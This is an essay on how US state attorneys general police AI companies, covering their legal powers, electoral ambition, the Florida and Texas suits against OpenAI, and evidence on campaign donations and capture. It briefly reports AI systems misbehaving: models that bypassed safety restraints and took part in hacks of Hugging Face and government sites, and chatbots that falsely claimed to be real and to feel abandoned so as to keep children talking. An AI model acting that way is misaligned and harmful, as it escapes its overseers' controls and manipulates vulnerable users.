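# The political economy of state-level oversight of AI companies

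## State officials who police AI companies, and what would make them reliable

In the United States, state governments do much of the policing of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged it to pass one and to leave the states able to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). In June, six months after President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly doing so. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes state officials also using older consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing statutes against AI firms.

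The central figure is the state attorney general (AG), the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. Most AGs win office in partisan elections, so they need campaign money and their party's support, and they often hope to win higher office. The companies they police can spend money on state politics, hire former officials, and choose the state where they incorporate or keep their headquarters. How reliably an AG will police an AI company depends on these pressures as well as on the text of the law.

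### The office of attorney general

Voters elect the attorney general (AG) in 43 states. The governor appoints the AG in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. In Maine the legislature chooses the AG by secret ballot, and in Tennessee the state supreme court appoints the AG, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, the AGs' nonpartisan national body. Elected AGs serve four-year terms, except in Vermont, where the term is two years. *AG 101*, a guide from the government-relations firm MultiState, counts 30 states with AG elections in 2026, so more than half of these offices were on the ballot in a year of heavy AI enforcement.

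The president nominates the US Attorney General, who heads the federal Department of Justice, the Senate confirms the choice, and the president can fire that person at any time. By contrast, a governor can fire a state AG only in Alaska and Wyoming, according to *An Overview of the Office of State Attorney General* by Tierney (2024), who was Maine's AG for ten years and now teaches the subject at Harvard Law School. Marshall (2006), in *Break Up the Presidency?*, traces the difference to the early states, which distrusted a single strong executive and split the power among several officers. Marshall also points out that a governor who has promised a business-friendly state may find the AG suing the state's own industries. In most states the governor can neither stop such a suit nor order one.

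Attorneys general still answer to voters, courts, the bodies that discipline lawyers, and the legislatures that write their statutes and fund their offices. Legislatures' financial control is limited, however. Tierney estimates that many offices get no more than 30 to 40 percent of their budget from direct appropriations, with the rest coming from client agencies, federal grants, settlements and other sources. Settlement money makes an office somewhat less dependent on the legislature, but it also gives the office a reason to favor cases that bring in money.

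California's office has about 1,300 lawyers, most have 200 to 250, and some of the smallest have about 150. In every office, the largest division advises state agencies and defends them in court, which leaves far fewer people free to study an AI company.

### The legal tools and their limits

State attorneys general (AGs) most often use consumer protection law. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices that its AG can enforce, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026) notes. A customer who sues for ordinary fraud has to prove that the seller knowingly lied and meant to deceive, and that the customer relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. An AG suing under a consumer statute doesn't have to prove intent or reliance, according to Open Casebook. Depending on the state, the AG can ask for court orders, civil penalties and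 refunds, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101*.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018) found significant gaps or weaknesses in almost all state consumer protection statutes. Alabama's, for example, exempts banks, insurers and utility companies, according to the center's state summaries. In Michigan, an appeals court barred the AG from sending subpoenas to the drug maker Eli Lilly over insulin prices because the federal Food and Drug Administration already regulated the company's conduct, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Recent Decisions on CID Enforcement*. If Congress sets up a federal regulator for AI models, developers could try the same argument in states with a similar exemption. These laws concern dealings with consumers, and a developer that trains a dangerous model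 and runs it only internally has sold consumers nothing. To bring a case, an AG would probably have to find something misleading in the company's public statements.

Charity oversight is a state attorney general's power to ensure that a nonprofit's assets serve its stated purpose. The National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do* lists it among the office's typical duties. It matters for AI mainly because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Charity oversight can affect how an organization governs itself, which a suit over advertising rarely does. But it can't be used against most AI developers, because they have no charity in their structure.

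A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as clean water or safe roads. Public nuisance claims come from the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, so an AG may be able to bring one without a new statute. Myers (2018), in *Common Law Powers*, calls the common law a vital source of power for AGs in new and developing areas. These powers vary by state. Marshall cites a 2002 ruling that Connecticut's AG has no common-law powers, and a 1908 ruling that Oklahoma's AG needed the governor's permission to pursue a nuisance suit against an oil company. Where the AG can sue, a judge still has to decide whether an AI product has harmed a right the public shares or only harmed many separate users.

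State attorneys general (AGs) rely heavily on investigative subpoenas, often called "civil investigative demands". These are written demands for documents or answers, and an AG can send one before any lawsuit exists, without a judge's approval or probable cause. Twenty AGs explained the practice to the US Supreme Court in 2025 in the *Brief for the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, the State of Washington*. Most recipients hand over the material. One that refuses typically faces no penalty until the AG goes to court and a judge imposes one, so a company with good lawyers can delay complying.

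In April 2026 the Supreme Court gave some subpoena recipients another way to resist. It unanimously allowed First Choice, a religious nonprofit in New Jersey, to proceed with a federal lawsuit over a demand for confidential donor information, as Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* (2026) explains. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) describes the ruling as one about subpoenas that chill protected speech. AI companies may well try to use the ruling, but a demand for safety-test records looks much less like a threat to speech than a demand for a list of donors.

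Several AGs can also investigate or sue together in a multistate action. Small offices share the cost, and the company has to deal with many states' laws at once. Tierney writes that the staff lawyers on these cases in effect work as a single national law firm. The best-known example is the $206 billion tobacco settlement of 1998, which AGs of both parties pursued. In AI, the broadest so far is a subpoena that New York's AG, Letitia James, served on OpenAI on June 12, 2026 for a coalition of 42 states. It demands records on the company's advertising and on how it keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The weakness of a coalition is that no AG can make another join.

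Nobody yet knows how far an AG can use these powers to restrict AI development. Florida's AG wants to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court determines that they are safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). That is a much larger request than a fine for a misleading advertisement.

### Governors, legislatures and agencies

State attorneys general enforce laws that legislatures write, and legislatures can widen or narrow their powers. New York widened them in 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the FAIR Business Practices Act, a consumer protection bill that Attorney General Letitia James had proposed, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026), a law-firm blog. Indiana narrowed them in 2023 by restricting contingency fees, which give outside lawyers a share of the winnings. An office with few lawyers of its own may have no other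 way to afford a big case. Some legislatures have also begun to pass safety statutes for the most capable AI models, and those too need someone to enforce them.

Governors sign or veto bills regulating AI companies and appoint the heads of many agencies, often while courting the same companies for jobs and investment. A separately elected attorney general (AG) can affect how much a governor achieves. The political scientist Nicholas Miras, writing for Good Authority, found that between 1974 and 2019 Democratic governors moved state policy further in a liberal direction when the AG was also a Democrat. Republican governors got no comparable help from a Republican AG. State agencies have narrower powers but can use them routinely. A medical licensing board or an insurance department deals with the same firms year after year and can refuse an approval without first winning a lawsuit.

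### What reliable enforcement means

Political economy is the study of how politics and economic interests shape each other. For an enforcement office, this means asking what the people in charge stand to gain or lose from a decision, and who has the money and motive to change those incentives. The incentives can affect enforcement even without corruption. For example, an honest attorney general with a small staff and an election in eleven months may have time for only one more case. If she has to choose between a roofing scam that has brought in two thousand complaints and an AI developer that skipped a safety test no voter has heard of, she will probably pursue the roofers, and the developer will go unpoliced.

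A state official who polices AI companies is reliable to the extent that she does four things. She learns of wrongdoing, which is hard with AI because the evidence is often in a company's internal records. She acts on what she learns, even if the company is rich or popular. She responds the same way to a donor and a political enemy who did the same thing. Finally, she gets the company to change its conduct.

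An attorney general can pass three of these tests and still fail. Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, sells an AI tutor to teenagers and falsely advertises that it has tested the product on conversations about self-harm. A former employee tells the attorney general, who subpoenas the test records and finds that there are none, so she passes the test of knowledge. She sues, although Larkspur's founder gave money to her last campaign. A year earlier she brought the same kind of case against a firm whose owner had backed her opponent, and the two cases together show will and evenness. Larkspur then settles for $4 million, about a day and a half of its $1 billion in annual sales. It admits nothing and promises to drop the claim from its advertisements. Teenagers keep using the untested tutor because the settlement dealt only with the advertising.

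The AG fails on effect, and a newspaper that counted lawsuits and penalties would give her top marks.

Outsiders can just as easily misjudge whether she treats companies evenly. If she had sued only the firm whose owner backed her opponent, that case might still have been sound on its facts, and her fault would have been not suing Larkspur too.

### The freedom not to act

A state attorney general's (AG's) decision to leave a company alone is usually lawful. Klein's *Does Method Matter?* recounts that the English attorney general could decline to prosecute by the middle of the eighteenth century, and American courts have mostly kept this tradition. According to Myers's *Status in State Government* (2018), Massachusetts's highest court ruled in 1975 that the AG's control over the state's litigation includes the decision not to appeal, even if the agency involved wants an appeal. Some states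 differ. Washington's supreme court, for example, made its AG appeal at the request of the state's lands commissioner, partly because state law gave the commissioner no other lawyer.

A member of the public is in a weaker position than the officials in those disputes, because the AG does not represent individual consumers. Someone injured by an AI product can file a complaint but generally cannot make the AG sue. If a statute contains a private right of action, that person can at least sue without the AG.

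There are good reasons to let state attorneys general (AGs) choose their cases. No office can pursue everything, and an AG required to bring every case would handle many of them badly. The evidence may also be thin, or another state may already be pursuing the case. Losing can be expensive too. A 2023 news report on the Open Casebook reading list describes an order that Washington's AG pay $4.2 million in fees in a consumer case.

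Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AG had a good reason for closing an investigation. State laws protect the confidentiality of these investigations, and the 20 AGs told the Supreme Court that in many cases a company's answers lead them to close the inquiry. The public then has no complaint or ruling to read, and often never learns that there was an inquiry. An AG who studied the records and found nothing wrong looks the same to the public as one who dropped the matter after a call from a donor. Anyone who judges AGs by the cases they bring is therefore working from a skewed sample.

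Multistate actions partly get around this problem, because a published list of the attorneys general who joined also shows who stayed out. Staying out is weak evidence on its own, since an attorney general might do so as a favor to the company or because she is preparing a harsher suit of her own.

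## How ambition for higher office shapes the choice of cases

A state attorney general (AG) can lawfully leave most companies alone, so she has to choose which ones to pursue, and her own career may influence the choice. Many AGs want higher office, most often the governorship, hence the old joke in state politics that "AG" stands for "aspiring governor". To win, they need voters across the state to know who they are, and a well-publicized case against a large company helps. An AG with staff for only one more case therefore has reason to prefer one with victims whom voters can picture, and with a result, or at least an announcement, before the next election.

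If the argument holds for AI, we should expect many cases about chatbots that harm children and very few about dangerous models that haven't yet hurt anyone. Each step in the argument could be wrong even if the others are right, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

### How many attorneys general seek higher office

Klein compiled the careers of AGs who served between 1970 and 2020. Of the 271 who first took the job by election, 62.4 percent later sought high political office, defined as governor, lieutenant governor, either house of Congress, vice president or president. Of the 153 who were first appointed, 17.0 percent did. For the governorship alone, the figures are 48.3 percent for the elected group and 9.2 percent for the appointed group. The gap is wider than in William Thompson's earlier study of 1930 to 1970.

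People who want to be governor may be the ones who choose to run for AG, so the difference between elected and appointed AGs doesn't show that elections make AGs ambitious. Appointees also served about half as long on average (3.5 years against 6.9), so they had less time to become known. And because Klein sorted AGs by how each one first took office, the appointed group includes some who soon had to face the voters, such as anyone a governor picked to fill a vacancy in Florida. By Klein's state-by-state figures, more than a quarter of the appointees served in states that elect their AGs.

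The share of AGs who ran for higher office also varies widely by state. During those 50 years, every AG in Missouri and Washington ran, but only one in nine did in Wisconsin. Maine's AGs, whom the legislature chooses, ran more often (55 percent) than New York's (44 percent). The share was 78 percent in California, home to several leading AI developers, and 30 percent in Delaware, where many large companies incorporate. Maine had 11 AGs over the period and the other states mentioned here had about ten or fewer, so one or two careers can change the percentages a lot.

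In June 2026, six state attorneys general were running for higher office, according to State AG Report's *2026 State Attorneys General Elections*. Phil Weiser of Colorado, Aaron Ford of Nevada, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma and Alan Wilson of South Carolina were running for governor, Ken Paxton of Texas for the US Senate, and Marty Jackley of South Dakota for the US House. Jacobson's *State Attorneys General* counted eight in August 2025, including Steve Marshall of Alabama and Chris Carr of Georgia, who were not on the June list.

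Six or eight out of 50 is a small share, but an AG may only need to run for higher office once. A dozen of the 50 governors in office when Jacobson wrote had been AGs. In 2024, sitting AGs won the governorship in North Carolina, Washington and West Virginia, according to the law firm Troutman's *2024 State AG Election Re-Cap* (2024). Term limits barred the AGs of Alabama, Michigan and Rhode Island from running again in 2026, so any of them who wanted to stay in elected politics had to seek another office.

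Most attorneys general who run for governor lose. In Klein's data, 131 of the AGs who first took office by election sought the governorship, and 41, a little under a third, won.

### Whether visible cases help a career

There is less evidence that big cases help an AG win higher office. Political scientists often assume that every politician would like a higher office, a desire they call "progressive ambition". Provost (2010) tested this assumption on AGs in *When is AG Short for Aspiring Governor?* and found that they start the job with differing levels of ambition, and that those active in multistate lawsuits are more likely to run for higher office.

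That correlation has several possible explanations. An AG who already plans to run may join lawsuits for the publicity. Energetic people may do more of everything, including suing companies and running for governor. Or a popular case may give an AG the idea of running. Provost's result also concerns who runs, not who wins. AGs may wrongly believe that lawsuits impress voters, but for predicting how an AG will behave, the belief matters more than whether it is true.

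### Which cases attract attorneys general

Provost (2006), in *The Politics of Consumer Protection*, used every multistate consumer protection case settled between 1989 and 1998 to study why some states joined far more often than others. Provost expected states with liberal electorates to join more, because voters choose most AGs, and expected a state's social and economic makeup to matter too. Participation rates supported both expectations, so AGs seem to respond to the people who elect them, at least in how often they join cases.

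The same article describes how these cases usually go. One state, or a small group, does most of the early investigation. After it sues, other states file their own versions of the lawsuit, help with the remaining work and share the settlement money. Most companies settle quickly, and some ask for as many states as possible to join the settlement so that nobody sues them later. The company typically pays, promises not to repeat the conduct and admits nothing. Joining late is very attractive to an attorney general because she can announce a victory over a national company after another office has done most of the investigating.

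Provost (2010), in *An Integrated Model of U.S. State Attorney General Behavior in Multi-State Litigation*, examined each state's decision whether to join each of 172 lawsuits filed and settled between 1989 and 2002. Attorneys general were more likely to join where consumer interests were strong, where the company's violations were severe, and where the settlement was large.

The finding on severity is encouraging, since severe violations are the ones an AG with no ambition for higher office should pursue. The finding on money is harder to interpret, because a large settlement gives an AG a large figure to publicize but also compensates more people. Provost accepts that seeking publicity and seeking compensation for more people would produce the same result.

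For AI, the most important limit is that the sample contains only lawsuits that at least one AG filed and settled, so it leaves out any danger that every AG ignored. A case over a catastrophe that hasn't happened would also lack most of what drew AGs to the cases in the sample. There would be no injured customers to complain and no losses to refund, and the violation might look like a paperwork failure until it turned out to be severe.

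### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive could work. An attorney general has enough staff for only one of two cases. The first is a suit against a company whose chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves. The second is an action against a developer that skipped the safety tests on a powerful model. That model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people. Winning the second case would halve the risk, saving 50 lives on average.

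The attorney general's payoff is the chance of success times the credit she gets from voters, minus the staff cost. Credit and cost are measured in the same arbitrary points.

| | Chatbot suit | Untested-model action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Credit if she succeeds | 10 | 4 |
| Staff cost | 2 | 3 |
| **Payoff to the AG** | 0.6 × 10 − 2 = **4** | 0.3 × 4 − 3 = **−1.8** |
| Average lives saved if she succeeds | 20 | 50 |
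| **Average lives saved, given the chance of success** | 0.6 × 20 = **12** | 0.3 × 50 = **15** |

The public would do slightly better if the AG chose the untested-model action, but she would do much worse. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the disaster wouldn't have happened anyway, so she couldn't point to anyone she had saved. If she did nothing, she would almost certainly never be blamed for it. She would prefer the untested-model action only if the credit for it rose from 4 to more than 23.

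A frightening incident could change the result quickly. Suppose a near miss makes the news, giving the AG better evidence and an interested public. If her chance of success rises to 0.5 and the credit to 15, the payoff becomes 4.5, and she switches cases. The argument from ambition therefore implies that AGs will tend to take up catastrophic risk after the first public scare, not that they will always ignore it.

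The calculation leaves out conscience. Plenty of attorneys general would take a hard, thankless case because they thought it was right, and the numbers don't measure how many.

### The chatbot letters and the count of enforcement activities

Most of what AGs did about AI in 2025 and early 2026 fits the prediction. In August 2025, 44 AGs wrote jointly to AI companies about chatbots that had romantic or sexual conversations with children. On December 9, AGs of both parties from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Friedman (2025), in *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, reported that the AGs blamed chatbots for contributing to deaths, suicides and hospitalizations for psychosis. Their examples included chatbots that claimed to be real and to feel abandoned in order to keep children talking.

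The AGs warned in the December letter that companies without adequate safeguards may be breaking state law, but the letter doesn't compel companies to act. Signing one is about the easiest public step an AG can take. Still, the AGs asked for more than warning labels. They wanted companies to test models before release for flattering or delusional answers, and to keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue. A company that took the second request seriously would have to change how it handles every kind of risk, including risks that no voter has complained about.

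The best available count, in Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026), covers 307 state enforcement activities in privacy, cybersecurity and AI from 2020 through April 2026. Only 36 of them, or 11.7 percent, were about AI, though the number rose from 9 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 and had already reached 12 in the first four months of 2026. The firm tagged 78 of the 307 as involving children's data, 3 as involving the safety of AI models, and 1 as involving the use of AI for cyberattacks.

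The "activities" include more than actions against companies. Seven of the 12 AI items from early 2026 were published guidance, advisories or statements of priorities. Troutman, which used AI to help compile the data, also lists one coalition of 57 states and territories. The country has only 56 AGs, including those of the District of Columbia and the five inhabited territories, so the count contains at least one mistake, though an error of that size wouldn't explain the gap between 78 and 3.

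Consumer protection law could also explain that gap, because it reaches a chatbot that misleads a teenager much more easily than a model that a developer runs internally. Even an AG with no interest in higher office would probably start with chatbots. Comparing elected AGs with AGs who never face voters, in states with similar laws, could separate the two explanations, but Troutman's count doesn't distinguish between these groups.

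The subpoena that Letitia James served on OpenAI for 42 states in June 2026 is a mixed case. James was running for re-election, and OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public only days before, which was very good timing for an AG seeking attention. But Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that the subpoena covers deep-learning models and internal company policies as well as advertising, health data, and the treatment of minors and seniors. If OpenAI hands over those records, the AGs may learn of safety problems that nobody outside the company knew to complain about. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

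Ambition probably explains who leads an investigation better than who signs on. It is unlikely that all 42 AGs were planning to run for governor, and Provost's account of multistate cases suggests that joining one takes few resources from a small office.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Governor Ron DeSantis appointed James Uthmeier as Florida's AG in 2025, when the previous AG left for the US Senate. Uthmeier, who had been DeSantis's chief of staff, had to face voters in 2026.

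On April 9, 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI. The same month, state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the man behind a deadly 2025 shooting at Florida State University. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. On June 1 he filed a civil complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the first such suit by any state, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). He accused them of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers, linked the product to suicides and "deadly rampages", and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable.

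Florida's candidate filing deadline was June 12 and its primary was August 18, according to Stateside's *Attorneys General Races Overview and Results* (2026). Uthmeier won the general election in November.

The suit fits the argument from ambition. It involves a famous company, a famous defendant, and dead and injured people whose stories voters already knew, and it was announced just before the campaign. But the timing doesn't prove a motive. Uthmeier had opened the investigation almost two months earlier, and the chat logs would have given any prosecutor a reason to act. He was also trying to keep his office, which isn't quite the same as seeking a higher one. Jacobson had rated Florida's race safe for the Republicans, so Uthmeier probably didn't need the case to win in November, though it may have helped discourage primary rivals.

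The credit came much faster than any result. More than three months after the press conference, the case had got only as far as a decision on which court would hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court, and by July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court because the federal court had no jurisdiction over Florida's consumer protection claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

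In June, Florida mostly asked for orders about OpenAI's dealings with customers, including orders to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to stop collecting children's data without parental consent, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by the privacy group EPIC. But on September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

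*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Florida cited material on children and occasions when OpenAI's models had bypassed safety restraints, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Florida also cited attempted hacks of US government websites and a report, published two days earlier, that OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with tens of thousands of incidents. Most of the investigated incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

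Uthmeier's request is the best counterexample to the prediction. Five weeks before an election, the AG asked a court to restrict the development of AI models, partly because of risks that had mostly not yet hurt anyone. But the request fits the version of the prediction in which an incident changes the payoff. Uthmeier made it only after the hacks were in the news, and by saying "Stop selling it to kids" in his public statement, he still talked about children.

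It is unclear how much the motion could change OpenAI's behavior. The company had recently announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. In response to the motion, a spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

Texas followed in late October 2026, when its attorney general's office sued OpenAI and Altman in state court, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The attorney general, Ken Paxton, was then in the last days of his campaign for the US Senate.

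### The case for ambitious enforcers

An ambitious AG may be better for the public than one who is content with the job. Suing a rich company is slow, risky and unpleasant, and the law rarely obliges an AG to do it, but someone who wants to be governor has a reason to try. An AG with no interest in another election may want other rewards, such as a partnership at a law firm that defends the same companies. Provost's finding that active litigators are more likely to run for office is encouraging on this view, because it suggests that ambitious AGs tend to work hard.

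Voters' concerns are also a legitimate guide to which cases matter. Electing an AG is supposed to make the office answer to the public, and some of the scholars Klein reviews argue that it improves both accountability and performance. The chatbot cases involve real teenagers, some of whom have died. An estimate that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster is a judgment, and experts disagree widely about such estimates. An AG who dropped a suicide case to pursue a predicted harm would therefore owe voters a strong justification.

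Critics of electing attorneys general (AGs) argue that voters don't know enough to hold them to account. This objection is weak for chatbots, since parents can see what a chatbot wrote to their child, but much stronger for models that are still being trained. Voters can't ask an AG to act on a failed safety test they've never heard of, and she gains no support from them by looking for one. Florida's September motion relied on incidents that OpenAI had acknowledged or journalists had uncovered. If those incidents had stayed secret, an AG following public concern would have had no reason to ask about model development. Rules that force companies to report incidents would therefore both inform the AG and give her issues she could win votes on.

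An attorney general can get credit for a lawsuit the day she files it, but changing a company may take years. If she is ambitious and successful, she will have left office by then. In Texas, Paxton gave up the office to run for the Senate, and in November Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won it from the Republicans. Johnson will have to decide whether to press, settle or drop a suit that Paxton filed shortly before the election.

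## Campaign money, private access and later jobs

An attorney general who runs for governor needs campaign money and, if she loses, a job. The companies she polices, and the law firms that defend them, can offer both. If she goes easier on them as a result, voters get less protection than they expected when they elected her.

Capture occurs when enforcement is skewed toward the interests of the regulated. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often end up running regulation for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later distinguished two degrees of capture. Weak capture reduces the public benefit of enforcement but still leaves people better off than they would be with none. Under strong capture, people would be better off without enforcement.

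Suppose an AG could win $50 million in refunds for a chatbot company's customers, but settles for $10 million after a friendly dinner with the company's lawyers. This is weak capture, because the customers still get $10 million. If the settlement also ends the customers' own lawsuits, which would have recovered $30 million, the capture is strong, because the customers end up with $20 million less than if she had not acted.

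Companies can try to influence an AG through donations, private access and the prospect of a job. A donation helps her win an election, access changes whose arguments she hears, and a job benefits her only after she leaves office. The evidence on each is mostly about drug makers, banks, phone companies and other older industries.

### Who pays for the campaigns

Companies can give to an AG's own campaign, but most states limit how much. They can give without such limits to the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA) and its Democratic counterpart, DAGA. Both groups raise money from companies and other donors and spend it on electing AGs of their party. RAGA dates from 1999 and became independent in 2014, according to Ballotpedia's *Republican Attorneys General Association*. DAGA was founded in 2002.

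The Center for Political Accountability's *Courting Risk* (2024) traced contributions to the Republican and Democratic Attorneys General Associations (RAGA and DAGA) from January 2014 to March 2024. Public companies and their trade associations gave RAGA more than $83.4 million, just over half of its total. They gave DAGA a little under $54 million, just under half of its total. The tobacco company Altria alone gave RAGA about $3.1 million.

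The totals have since grown quickly. RAGA (2026) reported raising $29.3 million in 2025, the most any AG group had raised in a calendar year. DAGA (2026) reported $28 million, more than double its totals for 2021 and 2023. DAGA claimed a record only for years without major elections, though the Washington Examiner's *Donors turn their attention to top cop races in midterms* called both groups' figures all-time records. DAGA aimed to raise more than $50 million in 2026. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) found that AI developers are among the donors to both groups.

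Donors give much of this money for reasons other than helping companies escape lawsuits. The directors of both groups told the Washington Examiner that donors care about the AGs' suits against presidents of the other party. Some companies may also want more enforcement against others. *Corporate Donations to State AGs Are Setting Records* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that corporate giving reached a record in 2026 as businesses turned to AGs for help with antitrust matters.

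Pooling the money also weakens the tie between a donor and any one official. When Altria gives to RAGA, RAGA decides which candidates benefit, and an AG who receives the money may not know or care that some of it came from a tobacco company. A company that wants a particular case dropped would do better to give to the AG directly.

### Whether donors get off lightly

Wiedemann (2022), in *The Firm-Level Effects of Political Connections to State Attorneys General*, tested whether companies benefit from direct gifts. The simplest test compares how often companies with and without a connection to the AG are investigated. In the full sample of 4,440 company-election pairs, the difference is about one percentage point at most and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

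That result could still hide a real effect. A company that expects legal trouble has more reason to donate, so donors may start out with a higher legal risk. If donations then reduce that risk, the two effects could cancel out.

Wiedemann got around this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which relies on the outcomes of very close elections being nearly random. Suppose one company gives to the Republican candidate, another gives to the Democrat, and the Republican wins by half a point. Both companies wanted a connection to the AG, and mostly by luck only one got it. If AGs later investigate companies that backed narrow winners less often than companies that backed narrow losers, the connection is probably the reason.

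The study covers donations by publicly traded companies and their political action committees in 230 AG elections between 1990 and 2018. Wiedemann dropped companies that gave to both the winner and the loser. Each remaining company gets a number X, the margin by which its candidate won (positive) or lost (negative). The outcome Y is 1 if the AG investigated the company in the four years after the election, and 0 otherwise. Wiedemann then fitted a line to the companies on each side of zero, giving more weight to closer races, and measured the gap between the two lines at zero:

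τ = lim(x→0⁺) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x→0⁻) E[Y | X = x]

The first term is the chance that a company is investigated if its candidate barely won, and the second is the chance if its candidate barely lost. A negative τ means the connection protects the company.

Only 33 of the 230 elections had a margin under 5 points. The sample contains 662 companies that donated in those races, and AGs investigated 53 of them, or 8 percent. Wiedemann estimated the gap six times, varying the adjustments and the cutoff for a close race.

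| Adjusted for | Races within | Change in the chance of investigation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2 points | −2.9 percentage points | No |
| Industry | 10.0 points | −3.2 | No |
| Company size and value | 9.6 points | −4.2 | No |
| Year | 3.7 points | −6.1 | Yes |
| Year and industry | 6.0 points | −6.2 | Yes |
| All of these | 6.3 points | −6.8 | Yes |

All six estimates point toward leniency, which is some evidence of an effect, but the three statistically significant ones are suspiciously large. Companies that narrowly missed out on a connection had an 8 or 9 percent chance of being investigated. Cutting that by 6 or 7 points would remove roughly three-quarters of the risk in return for a donation that most states cap. If companies could get that much protection for such a small price, we would expect all of them to donate. Statistically significant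 estimates from small samples tend to be exaggerated, and that may have happened here.

A more basic problem is that the randomness in this design comes from election results, so the 662 companies provide only 33 independent random events. To check whether this mattered, Wiedemann treated each of the 22 races with margins under 3 points as one observation and calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. The effect on investigations disappeared in this test. Wiedemann calls the investigation results suggestive, which seems right.

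The result for fines is weaker still, and it would be unwise to rely on it at all. Wiedemann writes that connected companies paid fines two to three times lower, but the estimates behind this are for the logarithm of the fine. Most fall between −1.8 and −3.3. If these are natural logarithms, they imply fines about 6 to 28 times lower. A sixth estimate, of −19.1, would make a connected company's fine about one two-hundred-millionth of anyone else's. Each estimate is based on 19 to 34 companies. The companies that won a connection had also paid higher fines than the others before the election, so the two groups already differed.

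Even a solid result would not show how the leniency works, because the data leave out inquiries that AGs quietly dropped. They include an investigation only if it ended in a conviction, a settlement or a public announcement that the AG was closing it.

### Evidence from federal regulators

Researchers have better records for federal agencies. In *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, Steel studied nearly two decades of investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, and found that companies raise their lobbying spending by about 32 percent when they come under investigation. There is weaker evidence that they also give more to candidates, and they shift their gifts toward incumbents, party leaders and committee leaders. This extra political spending by companies in trouble could have hidden an effect in Wiedemann's full sample.

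Steel's result shows that companies act as if political spending helps them, but not whether it does. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that companies with long-term political connections were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. Donations to politicians well placed to pressure the agency worked best.

*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* is the study closest to Wiedemann's in method. It used close elections to examine how the Environmental Protection Agency enforces the Clean Air Act. Politically connected companies faced less enforcement and lower penalties than unconnected ones, even though their emissions were no different and the agency investigated both groups equally often.

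If AGs' offices work the same way, favors would come late in a case, when the decision passes from staff to someone with political friends. A count of opened investigations would then miss most of them.

State AGs could be either more or less vulnerable than these agencies. SEC commissioners don't run for office, so a company has to give to a member of Congress and hope the member pressures the agency. An elected AG runs the office and takes the donations herself. But she also has to face voters, and an opponent can name her donors in a television ad.

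### What private access buys

In January 2013, AGs in 33 states began investigating whether the makers of 5-Hour Energy, a caffeinated drink, had advertised it deceptively. The next month DAGA held a weekend of dinners and fundraisers at a beach hotel in Santa Monica, California. Lori Kalani, a lawyer for the company, found Missouri's AG, Chris Koster, and told him his state was part of the investigation. Koster said he hadn't known. He phoned his office, and by the end of the weekend he had ordered his staff to pull out.

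Koster and Kalani both confirmed this account to Lipton (2014), whose Pulitzer-winning New York Times reporting drew on more than 6,000 emails from AGs' offices. Kalani's firm, Dickstein Shapiro, had taken Koster to dinners and given to his campaigns. Koster denied that lobbying had affected his decisions. He said he drank 5-Hour Energy himself and didn't think the investigation was merited.

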